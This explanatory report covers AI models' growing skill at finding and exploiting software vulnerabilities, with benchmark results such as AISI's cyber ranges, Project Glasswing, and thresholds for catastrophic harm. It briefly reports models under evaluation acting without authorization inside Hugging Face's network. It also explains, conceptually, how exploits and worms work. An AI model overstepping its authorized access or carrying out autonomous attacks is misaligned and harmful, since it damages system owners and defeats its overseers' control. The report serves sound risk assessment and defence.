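# How AI-driven vulnerability discovery bears on catastrophic risk

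## What do vulnerability discovery and catastrophic risk mean?

Vulnerability discovery is the search for flaws in software or hardware that an attacker could use to break a system's security. Security researchers, criminals and intelligence agencies have done this work for decades, by reading code and using tools that feed a program odd inputs until it crashes. General-purpose AI models now do it as well, and some of them also write the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm. People use "catastrophic" for anything from a billion dollars in losses to human extinction, which causes much of the disagreement about AI and hacking. Vulnerability discovery by AI bears on catastrophic risk through how much harm these models could cause, or help people cause, and how likely that harm is.

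### The life of a flaw

Suppose a programmer writes a file-sharing service that copies each incoming message into a block of memory with room for 256 characters, and forgets to check how long the message is. The service works. It passes its tests, because nobody tries a message of 300 characters, and it ships to several million machines. The missing check is a vulnerability. This one is an accident, though people also plant vulnerabilities on purpose, as Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, point out. (They work at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies the governance of AI, and most of the technical definitions below follow theirs.)

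A flaw is a zero-day as long as the vendor, the company that makes the software, does not know about it and so has not patched it. It may sit in the code for years before anyone finds it, and what happens then depends on who does. A researcher who wants it fixed will usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and publishing the flaw only after a fix is out or a deadline has passed. This keeps the details from attackers while the vendor works on a fix, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

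A criminal or an intelligence agency may prefer to keep a vulnerability secret and write an exploit, which is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to take control of a system or disrupt it. Secret exploits can leak. WannaCry and NotPetya, two very costly attacks of 2017, used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Both attacks came within three months of a group called the Shadow Brokers publishing the agency's code.

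Once the vendor learns of the flaw, it becomes an n-day, where n is the number of days since. The vendor takes time to write a patch, a software update that fixes the flaw, and users take more time to install it. The second delay is called the patch lag. On some machines it never ends, because the owner has forgotten the machine or needs it to keep running. Anyone can compare the old code with the patched code to see where the flaw was, so an n-day can be easier to attack than a zero-day on machines that still lack the patch.

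*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, separates these stages in its list of ways attackers might steal AI models. It has separate entries for attacks on software that the victim hasn't updated, on reported flaws that the vendor hasn't fully patched, and on individual zero-days. Another entry is access to zero-days "at scale", meaning that the attacker has a ready supply of them. The experts consulted for the report mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks but differed widely about access to zero-days at scale.

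The file-sharing service accepts messages from other machines without anyone clicking on anything, so an attacker could also use its flaw for a worm, malware that spreads from machine to machine without the attacker breaking into each one. A worm carries a payload, the part that does the intended damage, such as encrypting or wiping files.

Few exploits are good enough for a large worm of this kind. Some only give more privileges to an attacker already inside a system, and others only break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. Attackers often have to chain several exploits together. Halstead and Righetti define an "elite exploit" as one that needs no user action, runs code remotely with high privileges and works on more than 10 million systems.

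### Why finding and exploiting are different skills

Someone can find the flaw in the example by noticing the missing length check, or by sending a long message and watching the service crash. A defender then only has to fix the flaw, which may take a single line, but an attacker still has most of the work to do. The extra characters overwrite neighboring memory, and the attacker must learn what is stored there and choose those characters so that the machine runs the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. Modern operating systems deliberately make this harder, for example by placing programs at random locations in memory. The exploit must also work reliably on different versions of the software, and if the service runs with few privileges, the attacker needs another flaw to gain more. Many real vulnerabilities never lead to a usable exploit.

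The recent history of AI models bears this out. Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, and they report that the leading models of that period were strong at finding vulnerabilities but weak at developing exploits. That changed in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which they describe as dramatically better at exploit development, though they say they have not studied it in depth. By September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, claimed both skills for its model Astra. Its *Path to Astra* said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. This is a company's assessment of its own product, but it claims much more than the ability to find bugs, which is all that a count of discovered vulnerabilities measures.

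### How large is "catastrophic"?

The lowest threshold in common use comes from a statute, *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), which regulates the developers of the largest AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

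The statute also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. On a plain reading, the cyberattack clause doesn't cover an attack in which a criminal directs the model through every step, whatever the damage. The word "property" may also exclude some losses. Halstead and Righetti describe the California threshold as $1 billion of economic harm, and their own estimates include lost revenue and reduced consumption, which a court might not treat as damage to property.

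OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which capabilities need special safeguards, sets a much higher bar. A footnote defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition may soon change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, although OpenAI still judged Astra by it on September 1.

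OpenAI also uses the lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident, and it says that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The dollar thresholds in the two frameworks differ by at least a factor of 100.

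There is no agreed death toll that makes an event a global catastrophe. The phrase suggests harm across much of the world, and ten million deaths is a convenient round number for comparison. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, a toll that doesn't count the generations that would have followed. Some definitions of catastrophic risk include extinction as well as smaller disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people. It expressly included existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

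| Meaning of "catastrophic" | Casualties | Economic loss | Casualties as a multiple of SB 53's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (State of California) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property, in one incident | 1 |
| Severe harm (OpenAI) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | At least 20 |
| Global catastrophe | No agreed figure (10 million for comparison) | No agreed figure | 200,000 |
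| Human extinction | About 8 billion killed | The whole economy | 160 million |

The casualties in these definitions grow by about eight orders of magnitude from top to bottom. People who use different definitions can agree on every fact about a cyberattack and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from NotPetya at roughly $10 billion, which is ten times California's threshold (if all of it counts as property damage) but a small fraction of OpenAI's. They also note that there is little consensus in AI governance on which threshold is appropriate.

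The definitions also differ in whether they combine the harm from separate incidents. SB 53's threshold applies to single incidents. If AI models helped criminals carry out thousands of extra ransomware attacks (in which the attacker encrypts a victim's files and demands payment), at a total cost of $50 billion a year, that would be fifty times the threshold, but each attack could still fall below it. OpenAI's footnote doesn't limit the harm to a single incident, and the company's framework lists a greater volume of existing kinds of attack among the dangers of strong cyber capability.

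There is less evidence about the harms lower in the table. Researchers can study past attacks that caused billion-dollar losses, but the case for extinction rests on argument about events that have never happened. Even a tiny probability of extinction matters, because the harm would be so large. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, the same number as 160 incidents that kill 50 people each. This calculation is easier than estimating the probability well enough to use it, which may not be possible.

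### Who the attackers are

How much an AI model adds to the danger depends on who is using it and what they could already do without it. RAND's 2024 report sorts operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and other researchers have since adopted the scale. The table takes its short names from *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and its resources, examples and numbers of actors from Halstead and Righetti. Each budget is the most that an operation at that level would spend on one target or campaign.

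| Level | People and time | Budget | Examples of actors | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations | 100–1,000 |
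| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The levels describe operations, so a state that can run an OC5 operation can also run any lower-level one. Even the most advanced states seldom mount an attack at the top level. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives typical crimes for the lower levels. An OC1 criminal emails a company's staff to trick them into sending money. At OC2, one to three people steal data using passwords they bought, or break into networks and sell the access. An OC3 syndicate floods websites with traffic to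 knock them offline, or runs ransomware and demands about $100,000 from each victim.

For the most capable attackers, RAND cites figures of a different kind: a US Department of Defense allocation of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, alleged North Korean spending of $400 million to $800 million, and a 2023 remark by the then FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The budgets in the table can also mislead, because a state that has already paid for its tools and infrastructure can launch another attack for far less than it would cost to develop the attack from scratch.

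The numbers in the last column are rough, because they come from a small survey with 17 to 21 respondents in each round, but they show why so much of the debate is about "uplift", the gain in what a person or group can do with an AI model's help. Between 100 and about 1,000 actors can now run an operation at OC3 or above. If a model raised every OC2 hacker by one level, that number would grow roughly a hundredfold, even though the strongest states would be no stronger. Most of those hackers might not want to cause a disaster, but with tens of thousands of them, even a very small share who did would be dangerous.

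### Three routes to catastrophe

In a direct attack, a state, a gang or an individual uses a model to break into systems that many others depend on, such as the military and industrial systems that OpenAI names in its framework. Dangerous models can also spread through theft or open release. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, observes that whoever obtains the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gains a capability they can use immediately. AI systems can also act without authorization. In an incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July, models under evaluation took actions inside the network of Hugging Face, another AI company.

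## Why does general AI progress make models better at finding vulnerabilities?

Finding flaws in code takes much the same skills as writing it. It requires following what the program does, noticing what its author assumed, and thinking of a case where that assumption fails. AI developers have worked hard on programming ability because customers pay for it, so skill at finding vulnerabilities could be a by-product. If it is, every better general model will also be better at hacking, whatever its developer intended. In 2026, though, scores on hacking tests rose faster than one would expect if this were the whole explanation.

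### How a model audits code

Before language models, the main automated method was fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program random or slightly altered inputs, often millions of them, and records which ones make it crash. Good fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and build new inputs from the ones that reach new parts. A fuzzer would probably soon find the missing length check in the file-sharing service described earlier, since any message of more than 256 characters can cause a crash.

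Suppose, however, that the service also requires a four-byte checksum, a number computed from the message, and drops any message whose checksum is wrong. A random checksum is right about once in 4.3 billion tries (2^32), so almost none of the fuzzer's long messages reach the faulty line. An engineer can write extra code to get the fuzzer past the check, but only if they know the check is there.

A model can read the checksum code and compute the right number. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026, audits code. It studies the code, guesses where something could go wrong, checks each guess, and then delivers a report with a working exploit. In the example, the model would see that the copying function never compares the message's length with 256, and guess that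 the programmer expected some earlier function to reject long messages. It would look for that function and, if it found none, write a short script that sends 300 characters with a correct checksum and run it against a copy of the service. A crash would confirm the guess. If nothing happened, the model could read the logs, revise the guess and try again.

Testing matters because models also report flaws that aren't there. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's program for securing important software, gives figures for 1,752 reported flaws in open-source code that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

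Models began finding real flaws well before Mythos. In late 2024 Google's Big Sleep, a project of its security researchers and its AI laboratory DeepMind, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer on the same code for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and fix flaws without human help. In the final, those systems found 54 flaws the organizers had planted and 18 that nobody had planted. The teams had to build elaborate systems around their language models, often including fuzzers. By Mosk's description, Mythos Preview needs only a short instruction and access to the program.

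### Where the skill came from

Mosk says that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities, and that the ability came from better reasoning about code and from greater autonomy, meaning the model could work longer without human guidance. Outsiders can't check this because they can't inspect the training data. Even if it is true, the model may have had a lot of relevant practice. A company can leave out hacking exercises and still train a model on many programming tasks, some of which involve finding the kind of memory error that attackers exploit.

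Other evidence does point to a general cause. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, reported a strong correlation between models' general reasoning ability and their success at hacking exercises. They also found that models consistently failed tasks that needed long planning, and that a model whose first attempt went wrong usually failed to find the error and change course. Those weaknesses hamper ordinary programming too, so a developer who fixes them for programmers' sake will also produce a better hacker. That was in February 2026. Mythos came in April, and within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another general-purpose model, was nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). If Mythos's skill had depended on some trick known only to Anthropic, OpenAI would probably not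 have caught up so fast. (Both companies may have trained on hacking tasks, of course, and then the speed shows less.)

A finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests that task-specific training data matters as well as general reasoning ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the agency's March 2026 results on a simulated attack against a company. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. But they did much worse in phases for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

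### What the tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string. AISI found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level exercises in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. No model could complete any expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

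Each of these exercises tests one skill, so AISI also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting a corporate network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

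A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 (2 in AISI's first count). Ten attempts are too few to conclude with much confidence that Mythos is better at this range. But the later Mythos also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

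Both ranges were easier than a real target. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI also measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This limit makes models appear less capable than they are, but it keeps old and new results comparable.

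In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, which multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. The second estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

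Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. It is hard to say how much better, because AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can't measure its limit. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

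ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures the attacker's half of the work. It gives the model descriptions of 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the model has to exploit each one with V8's standard protections on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many of 16 capabilities the model achieves, and that a model that can run any code it likes gets all 16. Citing OpenAI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, scored 32. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it did not run its own code on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models did so on 20 of them on average.

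ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it doesn't measure how good the model is at finding one. Much of the evidence about Mythos has this gap. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported that the best models were already near the maximum score on every benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code. The closest thing to an exception was a private Anthropic test in which the model has to find a flaw and at least crash the program. Mythos Preview did so 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 61.5%, a real difference but not a dramatic one. In curl, a data-transfer program that people and AI tools had already checked heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

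Epoch, like Halstead and Righetti, concludes that models before Mythos were already good at finding flaws and that the clear leap in 2026 was in exploiting them. Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

### The December 2026 result

AISI has since tried a harder target, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps to simulate the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts on a machine that is connected to the network but has no login, and must obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research systems' administrator. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and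 predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both of OpenAI's Astra models reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models applied the same cycle to a whole network as in a code audit. AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges.

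The conditions still favored the attacker:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Protective software ran on the machines, but neither people nor AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them.
- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off for technical reasons.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
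- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services that they should first have had to break in to reach.

Because of that last mistake, the runs show much more about what the models can do inside a company than about how they would get in. The lack of defenders may matter even more. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the NCSC found in March 2026 that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. That was before Mythos and Astra, and a range without defenders can't show whether newer models are stealthier.

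### Did hacking skill outrun general ability?

For comparison, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures general ability by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. Its units are arbitrary; Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose in a straight line from then until about the start of September 2026, by 14 points a year. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. The index therefore shows general ability improving quickly, but with no extra acceleration in 2026.

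Hacking scores have risen above their own trend, while the general index has not. Epoch AI built a similar index from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, and on it Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. A straight line on one scale is compatible with repeated doubling on another, because an index point can stand for a constant percentage gain, so only the departure from trend needs explaining.

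Until then, models had improved at hacking about as fast as at programming. Using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long AI models can work alone, AISI calculated that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own figure for hacking tasks was 4.7 months. This similarity is probably the best evidence for the by-product account.

A likely reason for the later gap is that a computer can check whether an exploit works. In CyberGym, one of the tests in Epoch's index, the model has to produce an input that crashes a flawed program, and the crash counts only if the repaired version doesn't crash on the same input. In ExploitGym, the model has to read a secret string that it can reach only by taking control. A developer could use checks like these in training by having a model make thousands of attempts, scoring them automatically and adjusting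 the model to favor what worked. Legal arguments and plans for biology experiments are harder to score as easily and reliably. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI trained on exploits this way, and Anthropic's account implies that it didn't for Mythos Preview. But programmers also write automatic tests for ordinary software, and training against those could have indirectly improved the models' hacking.

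Small gains in reliability also make a larger difference in long attacks. If an attack needs 32 steps in a row with no second tries, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack in 3% of runs (0.9^32). At 95% per step it completes 19% of runs, and at 98% it completes 52%. Real runs allow second tries, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a steady improvement in reliability can look like a sudden leap when the test counts only finished attacks. Zero Energy, which one model never solved and the next always solved, may be an example.

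Spending more on computation also improves results. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, forty times the limit in its time-horizon tests, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the end. AISI says that recent models gain the most from a larger budget. A larger budget helps with hacking because the model can see when an attempt has failed and try again. On a defended network, failed attempts might alert someone, a risk these tests leave out.

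The gap may also be smaller than it looks. The low end of Epoch's interval for Mythos Preview is 3 months, about the same as GPT-5.5's result. An average over many fields can hide a jump in one of them, and tests quickly become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

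General progress, especially in programming and in long independent work, seems to explain most of the growth in AI models' hacking skill since 2024. It doesn't determine the timing, because hacking skill can be several months ahead of average capability. Someone who watched only a general index would have been surprised in April 2026.

### What a jump in hacking shows about other dangers

If a model leaps ahead in one dangerous skill without its developer aiming for it, that is weaker evidence of leaps in other dangerous skills than it seems. A leap in general ability would produce a leap in hacking, but so would easy automatic checks and long chains of steps, which many other fields lack. Telling these causes apart requires looking at those other fields, and the steady general index shows little sign of a broad leap.

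Progress in biology can follow a different path. By late 2025, before Mythos, models had far surpassed people with doctorates, who scored 38%, on AISI's biology questions. But AISI cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory, and it tests skills such as writing protocols and troubleshooting separately. A model can try an exploit hundreds of times in a day, while an experiment on living cells can take days, needs someone at a bench, and may fail for reasons that no log records. An ExploitBench score therefore doesn't show whether a model can help make a pathogen.

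Progress is uneven even among tasks that a model can do entirely on a computer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and found that models struggled to learn from experience.

The inference from hacking skill to other skills is safer for work that resembles hacking. A model that spends 15 hours forming hypotheses, running experiments and repairing its own tools can probably do other long technical jobs on a computer if the goal is clear and it can check its progress. Software engineering and parts of AI research fit that description. AISI's results don't show whether a model would attack anything unprompted, because AISI told the models to attack.

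If Anthropic's account of Mythos is true, developers can't keep a model from learning to hack just by leaving hacking out of its training, because the ability can come with the programming skill that customers want. Developers would have to test each new model for dangerous abilities they never tried to create.

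## What has AI bug-finding changed in software security so far?

In early 2026 Anthropic had a model that could write working exploits, but said it lacked safeguards strong enough for a public release. It gave the model to defenders first, and the months since provide the best evidence so far of how AI affects software security. People now find far more flaws than they did a year ago. Attackers exploit more flaws too, though the numbers are small and only a few cases have been traced to AI. Damage is harder to measure, and counts of flaws are a poor guide to it, because some flaws never hurt anyone and an exploited flaw may disrupt one company for an afternoon or shut down a thousand hospitals.

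### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive use on their own software and on open-source code. Mosk lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that Anthropic did not name. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries followed in June.

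Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of these numbers yet, because the partners keep the details secret until users have had time to patch.

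Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand the partners had fixed, but it did give a figure for a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. In that search, Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. By May 22, Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, which is 14% of those disclosed and about 1% of those flagged. Nobody had yet checked most of the other flagged flaws, and Anthropic had still to report another 827 that were confirmed.

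The 14% is an early figure. Anthropic's policy normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time was still left. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. But Anthropic also said the number was low partly because open-source maintainers were already overloaded.

### The load on maintainers

Many maintainers are volunteers. When a report arrives, a maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. They were already getting a flood of poor reports that other people had written with AI, and even false reports take time to reject.

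Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, says many of the bugs AI finds are hard to exploit. If he is right, maintainers are spending much of their time on flaws that no attacker would have used. But they can't ignore these reports, because it takes work to tell which flaws are harmless.

Companies have patched their own code faster than open-source maintainers have. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and a volunteer.

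### Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access

Disclosures were rising across the software industry in 2026, so comparing counts before and after April wouldn't isolate the effect of Mythos Preview. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 firms that had access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. He used public vulnerability records from October 2025 to September 2026, most of them CVEs, the numbered entries used to identify disclosed flaws. He subtracted the change at the Chinese firms from the change at the firms with access, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but adding the nine with usable records made little difference because they had published only ten flaws in that period.

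Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures at the firms with access rose by about 120%. Before the launch, the average firm disclosed 29 flaws a month, and Mosk estimates that access added about 36 a month. High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the increase wasn't mostly trivial bugs. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the flaws the average firm credited to its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, so the increase wasn't a backlog of old reports either.

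The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as banks and security companies, and that estimate works out at a rise of only about 40%, with weaker statistical support. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access after that, and the effect was still growing at that point. Firms outside China could also use strong public American models, which Chinese firms could not. Some of the 120% rise may therefore come from access to good American models in general, although Mosk still finds an effect of Mythos Preview after allowing for Anthropic's earlier models.

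The large firms did not get slower at fixing flaws. Mosk ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13% using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also shipped fixes as quickly as before. But these measures cover only fixed and disclosed flaws. The 13 firms together published roughly 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic's larger group of partners found more than ten thousand serious ones in about a month. Many of the flaws found may therefore still be waiting to be fixed or disclosed.

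Outside researchers began looking for flaws in different companies' code. Many earn bug bounties, which companies pay for each valid report, and they now had to compete with the companies' own AI-assisted teams. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who were active in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China, and were no more likely to stop working. The shift probably improved the security of some software that Mythos Preview never examined.

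The shift is less certain than the rise in disclosures. For the researchers who had concentrated on the 13 firms, it amounts to about one fewer flaw in those firms' code every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. Reports to the firms from outsiders still roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited flaws in 2024.

### Did attackers use the extra disclosures?

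Mosk found no sign that more disclosures led to more attacks on people who patch late. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

The number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the lower percentage of flaws exploited doesn't show that software became safer. Attackers used about 6.5 of the firms' flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. Before the launch, 13 firms published 29 flaws each a month, or 377 in total, and attackers used 1.7% of them. If each firm publishes 36 more flaws that attackers ignore, the total rises to 845 and the percentage falls to less than 0.8%, even though nobody has prevented an attack.

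Mosk reaches the same conclusion and calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. Over three months, the fall relative to the Chinese firms is no longer statistically significant, and that comparison includes only eight exploited flaws in the Chinese firms' products. His counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the 13 firms' products, but not a moderate rise or fall. Any benefit may also take longer to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-day exploits they used in mid-2026.

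The study's biggest limitation is that it doesn't measure whether users installed the patches. If a vendor publishes a fix and a hospital doesn't install it for three months, the hospital is in more danger during those months than before, because attackers can study the fix. The vendor's record shows a success either way. Mosk found that the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds for the 13 firms relative to the other large firms, so people who patch late have more reason to worry.

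The comparison also has limits. Anthropic chose which firms got access, and it chose some of the world's largest software makers. Chinese firms disclose less and follow stricter rules, which require them to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Mosk's method depends on those rules and disclosure habits not changing around April 2026, and he found no evidence that they did, but the groups remain very different.

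### Google's and VulnCheck's figures

The main source of industry-wide data is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but it recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

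Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days among them rose from 8 to 11 a month, with a jump to 22 in August. Subtracting the zero-days leaves n-days, which rose from about 2.5 a month to 7 and account for more than half of the overall increase.

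Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare patches with the old code and write exploits faster. That would fit the n-day figures, but Google hasn't shown that AI caused the increase. The link between AI and the rise in disclosures is also uncertain. CVE records have no standard way to mark a flaw that AI found, and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE, so Google believes that public data undercounts them.

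Half of the flaws that Google could identify as probably AI-found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI systems at critical infrastructure and other sensitive code.

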